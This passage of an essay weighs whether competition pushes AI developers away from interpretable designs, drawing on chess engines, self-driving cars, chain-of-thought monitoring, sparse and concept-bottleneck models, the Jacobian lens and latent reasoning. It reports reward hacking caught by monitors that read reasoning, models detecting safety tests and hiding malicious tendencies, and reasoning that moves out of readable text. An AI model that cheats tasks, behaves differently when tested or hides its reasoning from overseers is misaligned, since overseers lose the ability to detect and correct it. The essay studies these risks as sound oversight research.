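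Some users objected in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. One argued that the old terms corresponded to ideas in traditional strategy books, and that comparing the two evaluations helped players understand the network. The programmer amchess (2023) said he would keep the formula in his own engine, ShashChess, for teaching. Another participant replied that there was room for such engines, but that Stockfish's goal was to get stronger, and that it was hard to justify spending testing time on code that didn't help.

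Nobody is harmed when a chess engine misjudges a position for reasons that people can't follow. This corresponds to r = 0 in the two-developer game, where even a tiny advantage is enough for the opaque design to win. Stockfish shows how thoroughly a project can select for strength when it measures strength over tens of thousands of games and opacity does it no harm. It is much weaker evidence about developers who would suffer from an accident.

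The loss of legibility was also smaller than it looks. The search is still an explicit procedure, and even the old engine examined too many positions for anyone to read every evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson call the network a black box and say that its strength came with a loss of interpretability, but they still learned about it by probing it and fitting a simple sum of concepts to its outputs. They found, for instance, that the network could recognise certain threats without looking ahead.

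Human chess knowledge has meanwhile returned in another form. The network in Stockfish 18, released in 2026, has inputs that developers designed to show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each version gained up to about 45 points on the one before, partly because of improvements elsewhere in the engine. These inputs mean the network doesn't have to learn everything from scratch, but they don't give users back a list of reasons for its evaluation.

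### The unsettled contest over driving software

In self-driving cars, where opacity could kill people, neither modular nor end-to-end designs have clearly won. A modular system has separate stages for identifying vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, predicting how road users will move, and planning a path. After a crash, engineers can check whether the system failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist but predicted the wrong turn. A fully end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into driving commands, and the network's intermediate steps don't have to make sense to a person.

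Tesla moved towards the end-to-end design with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached many customers in 2024. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Waymo, a sister company of Google, built its service on separate stages, but most of those stages are also neural networks. In late 2025, it described a system that it trains end to end but that still produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which engineers can inspect and test. The choice in self-driving is therefore whether a learned system should have intermediate outputs that people can read, which makes it a better test of legibility than any of Sutton's cases.

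Waymo had a stronger published safety record than Tesla in 2025. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. When it began offering some rides without one in January 2026, it had no comparable record of driverless miles. Most Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving must supervise it. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation into reports that cars using it had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

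This record doesn't prove that modular software is safer, because other differences between the companies could explain the results. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and they operate in areas that the company has mapped in detail. Tesla relies on cameras and wants its software to work almost anywhere, which could make its cars cheaper and its market larger. Still, readable intermediate outputs did not stop Waymo from running a driverless service before Tesla. A developer might also keep these outputs because they help it locate faults, which is useful when it has to explain crashes to regulators. But Waymo has itself moved towards training the whole system together, so end-to-end learning appeals even to the firm with the more legible design.

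### Brooks's reply and Sutton's own doubts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), arguing that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different part of their design. Image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small filters across the whole picture. People built that in because they know that an object stays the same when it moves within the frame. People also choose a network's architecture and prepare its training data. Brooks added that learning on this scale consumes huge amounts of data and energy, and he doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

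Sutton had partly anticipated the point about images, since his essay says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The two men differ over how much structure to build in, and most of the evidence since 2019 favours Sutton on the value of scale. But Brooks's objection still matters for oversight, because if people still design the structure in which learning happens, they can in principle choose structure that also helps overseers. His way of counting costs matters too, because a developer that must pay for inspections, fault-finding and accidents may find an interpretable system cheaper overall even if it scores slightly worse.

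In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether large language models follow his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge by learning to imitate text that people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, a way of learning from experience, so the shift may happen within language models rather than through their replacement.

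This would be worse for overseers than the prospect in the original essay. Models write readable reasoning largely because they learned from human writing. If successful systems stop relying on human writing because it holds them back, their reasoning may stop being readable too. However, Sutton's prediction is about where performance will come from, and developers, customers or regulators could still require a system that learned mostly from experience to explain itself in words.

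### Written reasoning as a method that scales

Chain of thought (CoT) is the clearest counterexample to the idea that scalable methods must be opaque. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, traces it to late 2020, when anonymous 4chan users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved more mathematics problems if they asked it to show its work. Nye and colleagues studied a version they called "scratchpad" in 2021, and Wei and colleagues introduced the term "chain of thought" in 2022.

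CoT is the kind of method Sutton recommends. It is general, since the same technique works for algebra, programming and planning without anyone supplying rules for each kind of problem. It also turns extra computation into better answers, because a longer CoT means more forward passes. Yet it made models easier to read. The essay argues that before CoT, each generation of language models was more capable and harder to understand than the last. Afterwards, a model could improve by thinking for longer, and its thinking appeared as text. The essay cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that saw only the model's code caught about 60% of the most common kinds of cheating, while one that also read the CoT caught 95%.

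At first, this legible design improved performance. Models that reasoned in text scored higher on hard problems than models that answered at once, and readers could see more of how they reached their answers. Competition therefore pushed all the leading developers to adopt the design.

Developers adopted chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning because it raised scores, and its readability was a by-product. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* calls this extraordinary luck and compares CoT with human language to explain why CoT might not stay readable. Speakers shorten words and invent new ones, but they can't go too far, because listeners still have to understand them. A CoT can lead to the right answer even if no person can follow it, and since each token costs money, training and deployment favour shorter text.

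Some drift toward illegible reasoning has already happened. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, wrote reasoning that was nearly unreadable in places, with phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions". But according to the essay, the reasoning of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively easier to read, which it tentatively attributes to deliberate correction. If that is right, a leading developer reversed the drift during intense competition and still went on to release stronger models. This would be an example of the deliberate correction that can stop opaque designs from taking over. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or whether it gave up any performance to do so.

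The history supports a narrower claim than the argument that competition selects against interpretable designs. Methods that improve with more computation tend to displace methods that don't, and competition makes it hard for developers to hold out against them. These methods have often been opaque, as in speech recognition, computer vision and Stockfish's evaluation function, but the search Deep Blue used to win in 1997 was not, and chain-of-thought (CoT) produces reasoning that people can read. Developers never selected CoT for its readability, so its success is no assurance that they will keep it once a less readable method scales better.

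## Experiments on models built to be interpretable

Sutton's cases don't show how much readability itself reduces performance. A better test is to train a readable model and an opaque one for the same task and compare their scores. Researchers have run many such tests on tables of data, such as patient or loan records, but far fewer on language models.

### Predictions from tables

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and other institutions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of opaque models with a separate program that tries to explain them. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, reports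 that most algorithms predict about equally well from data in tables, and rejects the idea that people must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model.

Additive models are among the most successful readable designs for tables. Such a model calculates

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ),

where b is a starting value, each x is one column of the table, and each f is a curve that training fits to that column. The curves can bend, so a model can treat both very low and very high blood pressure as dangerous. Suppose a bank's model starts at −2.0, adds 0.9 for an applicant's heavy debts and 0.3 for a short credit history, and subtracts 0.6 for a steady income. The score is −1.4, which the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns into a 20% chance of default. Without the 0.9 for debts, the chance would be 9%. This explanation is exact, because the model does nothing except add these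 numbers.

In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They trained models 68,500 times while searching for good settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to have disadvantaged either kind. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes this as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Additive models could still be less accurate on particular datasets, and a lender with millions of customers might choose a less interpretable model for a small gain in accuracy.

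Additive models do worst when the effect of one column depends on the value of another. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, a model that only adds one number for each drug cannot represent the danger. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such interactions dominate, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. Developers can add a term for a pair of columns, which a person can still read as a coloured grid. But 20 columns form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a term for three columns does not fit on a flat chart.

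Language consists largely of interactions between words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that adds one contribution per word gives both the same score. A table column such as income also means something before training starts, whereas a language model has to build its concepts from tokens that mean little separately. On tables, large collections of decision trees, which are also opaque, generally beat deep neural networks, so the tabular results come from a field where deep learning has no great advantage.

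The tabular results weaken the idea that opaque models spread only because they predict better. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin also co-wrote, claims that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, many opaque models were adopted without being compared with an interpretable one. Rudin also pointed out that companies can profit from keeping a model secret. A rival can copy a short list of rules once it sees them, so a company might prefer an opaque product even if it predicts no better. Competition would then select for opaque models because firms could charge more for them.

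### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons. In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to discourage this with the softmax linear unit, a small change to the formula that sets each neuron's output. The new formula multiplies each neuron's value by a share that is larger for neurons with larger values. If one neuron out of four has the value 4 and the others have 0, its output is about 3.8. If all four have the value 1, each outputs 0.25. This favours representing a concept with one strong neuron over several weak ones. In blinded tests, people could explain more of the neurons than in ordinary models, and the new models performed almost as well. But the researchers also found signs that the change had made some other concepts harder to find, so the gain in interpretability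 may be smaller than it seemed.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening this limit gradually over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, the model could not easily spread a concept across many neurons.

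To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A pruning program searches for the smallest set of neurons and similar units that can still do the task. It freezes every other unit at its average value, so those units can't carry information about the example. The remaining units must reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These units and the connections between them are the circuit for that task. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

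The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then carries the record to where the quotation has to end. The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing the few units in a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed.

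Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this signal, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability, which were not designed to be readable, failed in the same way, so studying the readable model helped reveal a weakness in opaque ones.

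A sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. If costs rose in proportion, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Even a company with no competitors would refuse to pay that, so competition is hardly needed to explain why nobody sells such a model.

Some of this penalty may be temporary. For example, many neurons stop working during sparse training, and better methods might prevent this. The hardware problem is harder to fix. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Sparse models use the fast units poorly because their weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues think that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap,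 because the chips would need extra space for wiring between arbitrary points. They conclude that these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model without adding non-zero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models have thousands of times as many. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights individually, unlike those in the dense models tested. This is further evidence that the design is interpretable, but it does not make the models less expensive.

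Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

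### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes part of a model readable using far fewer resources. The model first estimates how strongly each of a set of human-named concepts is present, then makes its prediction from those estimates. In a bird classifier, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape. A user can see which concepts led to an answer and change one to see how it affects the answer.

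Concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because the named concepts leave out something the model needs, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of readable designs. The loss depends on the task. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built models that matched and sometimes beat opaque ones at classifying texts, where a few concepts may be enough. They describe generating text as more challenging. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports models with up to 3 billion parameters (trained weights) and more than 700 concepts that predicted protein sequences about as well as standard models. But biologists had already labelled proteins by their properties, while no such labels existed for the text of the internet.

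Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, made its own. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens. The company then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Between the main network and the final layer that chooses words, it placed a module that splits the score of every possible word into three parts:

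score of a word = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose the word "goal" scores 4.1 after "the striker scored a". The labelled concept "football" might contribute 3.1, concepts the model learned on its own 0.8, and the remainder 0.2. These contributions add up exactly to the score. An operator can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining, so the design adds some control. Simply subtracting the concept of academic publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, so the developers added a filter to prevent this.

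According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company measured this itself and has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of interpretability on the score. Steerling-8B might trail because of the concept module, less computation, or both, and better training data could hide part of either loss.

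Madsen and colleagues' smaller experiments isolate the penalty better. They trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation, using the same data and optimiser. Adding the module changed what they call the compute-optimal scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and they conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. The module made up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they calculate that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's.

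However, a fixed difference in exponents can mean that a readable model needs proportionally more extra computation as scale increases. Suppose an opaque model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C is computation relative to some starting point, and a readable model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.048). To match the opaque model, the readable one would need about 33% more computation at a thousand times the starting point and 78% more at a million times. These exponents are invented, and the concern disappears if the offset affects only the best division of computation between model size and data. Madsen and colleagues also report that their small-scale results predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11 nats, the unit of loss they use. This corresponds to an error of up to about 12% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. An error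 that large could easily obscure a penalty of a few per cent.

Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The module explains how concepts become words, but an ordinary transformer still decides which concepts are present. A concept labelled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender. Their measure of how much the concepts explain also counts unlabelled concepts, which nobody named in advance. If labelled concepts supplied 10% of a prediction, unlabelled ones 80% and the remainder 10%, the measure would be 90%. Knowing that a sentence drew on "football" or "formal tone" would also be of limited use to an overseer worried about deception.

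### Equal data, equal computation and equal price

These experiments hold different things constant, so their penalties are not directly comparable.

| Readable design | What the comparison holds equal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive models on tables, tested by Kruschel and colleagues | Data | No strict trade-off in accuracy |
| Sparse transformers, tested by Gao and colleagues | Capability | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
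| Smaller concept models, tested by Madsen and colleagues | Computation, through fitted curves | Small, fixed change in scaling exponents |
| Steerling-8B against other developers' models | Approximate model size | Within about 10% of their average score, with 2 to 16 times less computation |

Comparing models trained on equal amounts of data is fairest when data are scarce, as in medicine. It is a poor test of a design that needs more computation to learn from the same examples. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) compares models by amount of training data, and reports that its model performs "within range" of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much. Even a comparison with the same number of tokens would not be quite equal, because the concept labels give the model information that ordinary text lacks.

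Comparing models at equal computation is closer to what a large developer cares about, but it can still be misleading. A sparse model might take much longer than a dense one to do the same number of useful multiplications, because they run on the slower parts of the chip. Counting only training computation also leaves out the work of labelling a trillion tokens, although a developer could reuse the labels for later models.

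None of these experiments compared models at equal price, as a buyer or a finance department would want. That comparison would include the cost of hardware, labelling, each answer and the staff who interpret the model. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher's working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, all for very simple tasks. The comparison would also include savings. Guide Labs claims that adjusting concepts can replace thousands of safety-training examples, and an interpretable model may avoid other expenses where the law requires explanations. The penalty at equal price could therefore be larger or smaller than the penalty at equal computation.

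No developer has reported testing any of these designs in a frontier model. Steerling-8B, the largest of the language models here, was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and is small by 2026 standards. Its results make it hard to argue that interpretable language models must be very weak, but they don't show whether a leading developer that added a concept module would sacrifice no performance or enough to lose its lead.

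### Reading an opaque model after training

Developers can also train whatever model performs best and build tools to read it afterwards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes one of the most promising of these tools. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model not redesigned for the purpose.

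Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in its activations would alter the activations in the final layer, then average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix. To read a new activation, they multiply it by its layer's matrix and apply the model's normal procedure for turning activations into words, which produces a ranked list of words. In one test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

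Gurnee and colleagues also checked that these representations affect what the model says. They asked it to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer representation for the rugby one, the model named rugby. They then split the model's representations of many concepts into a part the lens can read and a part it can't. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

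The lens can reveal things that overseers want to know. During safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside the model, which suggests that the model had detected the test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

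Developers can also use the link between what a model might say and how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted. On a test in which an earlier step had fabricated a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the ethical concepts that training had added. This is encouraging for control, but it also means that training can change what the lens displays, so a careless developer might train away the warning words and leave the bad behaviour in place.

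The lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer and requires no change to the model, so its performance penalty is close to zero, compared with a hundredfold or more for sparse weights. But there is no guarantee that its readings are clear or complete. Each reading is a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together without showing how they are related. Some readings make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that well-practised processing can bypass the representations that the lens reads. A harmful habit might bypass them too, and the researchers decline to claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

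Madsen and colleagues object to after-the-fact methods in general, because ordinary training does not push a model toward a structure that such methods can recover. They cite evidence that one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds different features when researchers change only the random starting point. This criticism applies less to the Jacobian lens, because its matrices come from the model's own calculations and its swaps change the output as predicted. But the matrices are averages, and nothing in training makes them accurate in any particular case. Steerling-8B, by contrast, gives an exact account of its final step but doesn't explain the many layers of computation before it.

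A developer can more easily adopt a tool that leaves the product unchanged than a design that might weaken it, whether or not a rival is close behind. How much such tools lower r, the accident risk in the two-developer game, depends on how much of a model's dangerous reasoning they can detect, which Gurnee and colleagues do not establish.

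## Experiments on reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden activations

Tools that read activations, such as the Jacobian lens, become more important if models stop writing down their reasoning. Since 2024, researchers have built several kinds of language model that do some of their multi-step reasoning in activations. Comparing these with ordinary models gives a rough idea of how much performance developers lose by keeping the reasoning in words, at least for small models.

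### How a model carries a result forward

Each layer of an ordinary transformer can use information from earlier tokens, because the model stores some of the activations it computed for them in a key-value cache. But a layer can only use what the layers below it produced. If layer 40 computes a result, layers 41 and above can use it for every later token, but layers 1 to 40 cannot.

Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, and each step needs the previous result and uses two layers. A model with 60 layers can complete 30 steps before it reaches the top layer. Step 31 has to start again at the bottom layer, so the model must first write down the result of step 30.

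*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without writing out its steps. Coconut takes the last hidden state, which is the activations of the model's final layer, and feeds it back in as the next input in place of a token. After reading a question, the model repeats this a set number of times, then returns to ordinary text. Each step can start from the full hidden state of the previous one, with no words in between.

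The recurrent-depth model in Geiping, McLeish and colleagues' *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) instead repeats some of its layers. Two layers turn the input into activations, a block of four layers processes them repeatedly, and two final layers predict the next token. With 32 repetitions, the data passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. The model still writes a token after each full pass, so recurrent depth makes written reasoning less necessary but does not eliminate it.

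### What a wider channel is worth

People who expect latent reasoning to outcompete reasoning in text often argue that a token carries far less information than a hidden state. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 128,000 bits, about 7,700 times as much.

This ratio greatly overstates the usable gain. Only the token returns to the bottom layer, but higher layers can still read earlier activations from the cache, so information left out of the token isn't all lost. Many of the 128,000 bits are also redundant or too fine to affect the next layer. Most importantly, a wider channel adds no computation, since a forward pass does the same amount of work however much information it receives from the previous one.

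Coconut's main experiments used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, whose hidden state holds nearly 800 times as many bits as one of its tokens. On school mathematics problems, however, Coconut cut the average number of tokens and latent thoughts only by a factor of three, from 25 to about 8, and it answered fewer problems correctly than GPT-2 did when reasoning in text.

In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the wider channel more directly. Their model writes ordinary tokens but combines each token with the last hidden state before feeding the result back in. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Models with this feedback matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and generating each token took less than 1% more computation.

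The feedback requires extra computation during training because the model processes some of the text more than once. Wang and colleagues found that training was stable with a schedule in which 75% of the batches took one pass, 22% took two and 3% took three. This schedule requires 0.75 + 2 × 0.22 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.28 times the computation of an ordinary run on the same text. If it delivers the 1.5-fold gain, the feedback saves about 15% of the training computation. When the model also read each prompt two or three times, it matched ordinary models trained on twice the text, which would raise the saving to about 36%. Processing every prompt would then take two or three times as much computation.

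A saving of 15% would be worth having on an expensive training run. It is also tiny compared with what the bandwidth ratio suggests.

### Coconut and its controls

Coconut first trains a model to reason in text, using full written solutions. In each later stage, the researchers replace one more written step with one or two latent thoughts, and train the model only to predict the text that remains. The latent thoughts therefore only have to help predict that text, and don't have to summarise the words they replace.

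Hao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic puzzles about invented creatures. Each puzzle in ProsQA, the harder of the two, lists rules such as "every yimpus is a boompus", and the model has to find the chain of rules that leads from a named individual to the right category. They trained on about 386,000 examples for GSM8K, 9,000 for ProntoQA and 18,000 for ProsQA.

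| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens instead of latent thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Gradual removal of the written steps, no latent thoughts | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Written reasoning scored almost nine points higher than Coconut on mathematics. But Coconut took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning, so a developer might still prefer it where speed matters more than accuracy.

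Latent reasoning appears to do much better than written reasoning on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues explain this as a kind of search, in which a latent thought keeps several possible next steps open while a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the model first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category that led nowhere. After one more latent thought, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

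The paper's own controls weaken this explanation. A model that went through the same stages of training with blank tokens, which carry no hidden state back to the bottom layer, scored 96.6% on ProsQA. A model that learned to do without the written steps scored 98.2%. The gradual training therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, and the latent channel for little of it. On GSM8K the latent channel did matter, since Coconut scored ten points higher than the blank-token model, but Coconut still scored lower than the model that reasoned in text.

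The method has also shown smaller gains on larger models. Coconut raised Llama 3.2-3B's GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% without written reasoning to 31.7%, but raised the larger Llama 3-8B's only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to switch to reasoning in hidden activations because they have had so much training on language. They report no score for these models with written reasoning, so the comparison leaves out the design that a developer would give up by adopting Coconut.

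### Looped models

Geiping's team trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens, using a US government supercomputer. They randomly varied the number of times the loop repeated during training so that the model would work with any number of repetitions. With one repetition, the model solved none of the GSM8K problems. With 32, it solved 42% under the more lenient scoring method.

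Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model that ran its middle block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10% of GSM8K and the comparison model about 2%. The difference was much smaller on a test of simple scientific facts. The two models had the same training data and number of parameters, but the looped model used more computation. They say that training it took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, which means the comparison model used roughly a ninth as much.

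Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so we can roughly compare the looped model with an ordinary one trained with similar computation. By this measure, the looped model used about 32 billion × 0.8 trillion. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, used about 10% more. OLMo 2 solved 66% of GSM8K and scored 57% on a set of hard science questions, on which the looped model scored 38%. OLMo 2 also needed only about a seventh as much computation per token to run as the looped model.

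The best-known result for recurrent depth therefore gives no evidence of an advantage given the same amount of computation. This doesn't prove that looping is a poor use of computation, because OLMo 2 had more carefully chosen data and Geiping's team could do only one full-size run, on a largely untested data mixture.

ByteDance's Ouro models are stronger evidence. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, passing the data through the whole stack of layers four times. They report that the two models match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively, on most benchmarks.

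| Benchmark | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B (ordinary) | Gemma 3 4B (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74.6% | 76.6% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 81.6% | 83.1% | 68.7% |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 90.9% | 62.3% | 68.6% |

Ouro 2.6B saves memory, but its four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion. It therefore uses more computation per generated token than Qwen3-8B, the model it matches. Training Ouro 2.6B, including the period when ByteDance used eight loops, took roughly 30% of the computation used to train Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3 was trained on more tokens, 36 trillion in total.

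That would be a large advantage if looping caused it. However, Gemma 3 4B also beat Qwen3-8B on MATH500, with about an eighteenth of the training computation and no loops. Scores on this benchmark evidently depend a great deal on other differences between developers, such as their data. The last stage of Ouro's pretraining included many worked solutions. In smaller controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts.

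Ouro's lead also shrank when all the models reasoned in text before answering. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition, Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 50.3%, Qwen3-4B scored 51.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 66.7%. This may be because written reasoning already gives an ordinary model the extra steps that loops provide. Differences in the later stages of training could also explain it.

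Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in written reasoning, did not improve Ouro at first. The standard software for generating practice answers quickly is designed for models in which every token takes the same path, but Ouro can stop looping early. Zhu and colleagues saw no gain even when they fixed the number of loops at four, perhaps because such small models had little left to learn.

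*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports more success with a method that also rewards the intermediate loops. Trained this way, Ouro 2.6B scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 3.3% for a version of Qwen3-4B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the test used the usual 30 problems, that is eight correct answers against one. Ouro used far more computation per token, so the paper describes the result as a trade of computation for accuracy. The baseline score is also surprisingly low, because Qwen3-4B scored 51.3% on the 2025 AIME in ByteDance's tests. This suggests that the paper used a weaker version of Qwen3-4B or set tighter limits on how long it could reason.

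### Counting the steps nobody can read

Latent reasoning comes in degrees, so overseers need a way to measure how much of it an architecture allows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

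They break the model into very simple operations with at most two inputs, so that the count doesn't depend on what an engineer calls a layer. Steps that can happen at the same time count as one. Multiplying two numbers takes one step. Adding four numbers takes two, because the additions can happen in pairs, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n, rounded up.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

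- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple cut-off function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds up four numbers and applies the cut-off, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds up four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

The opaque serial depth is 9. If a developer ran the second hidden layer three times before producing the output, the depth would be 17 (2 + 3 × 4 + 3), without adding any weights.

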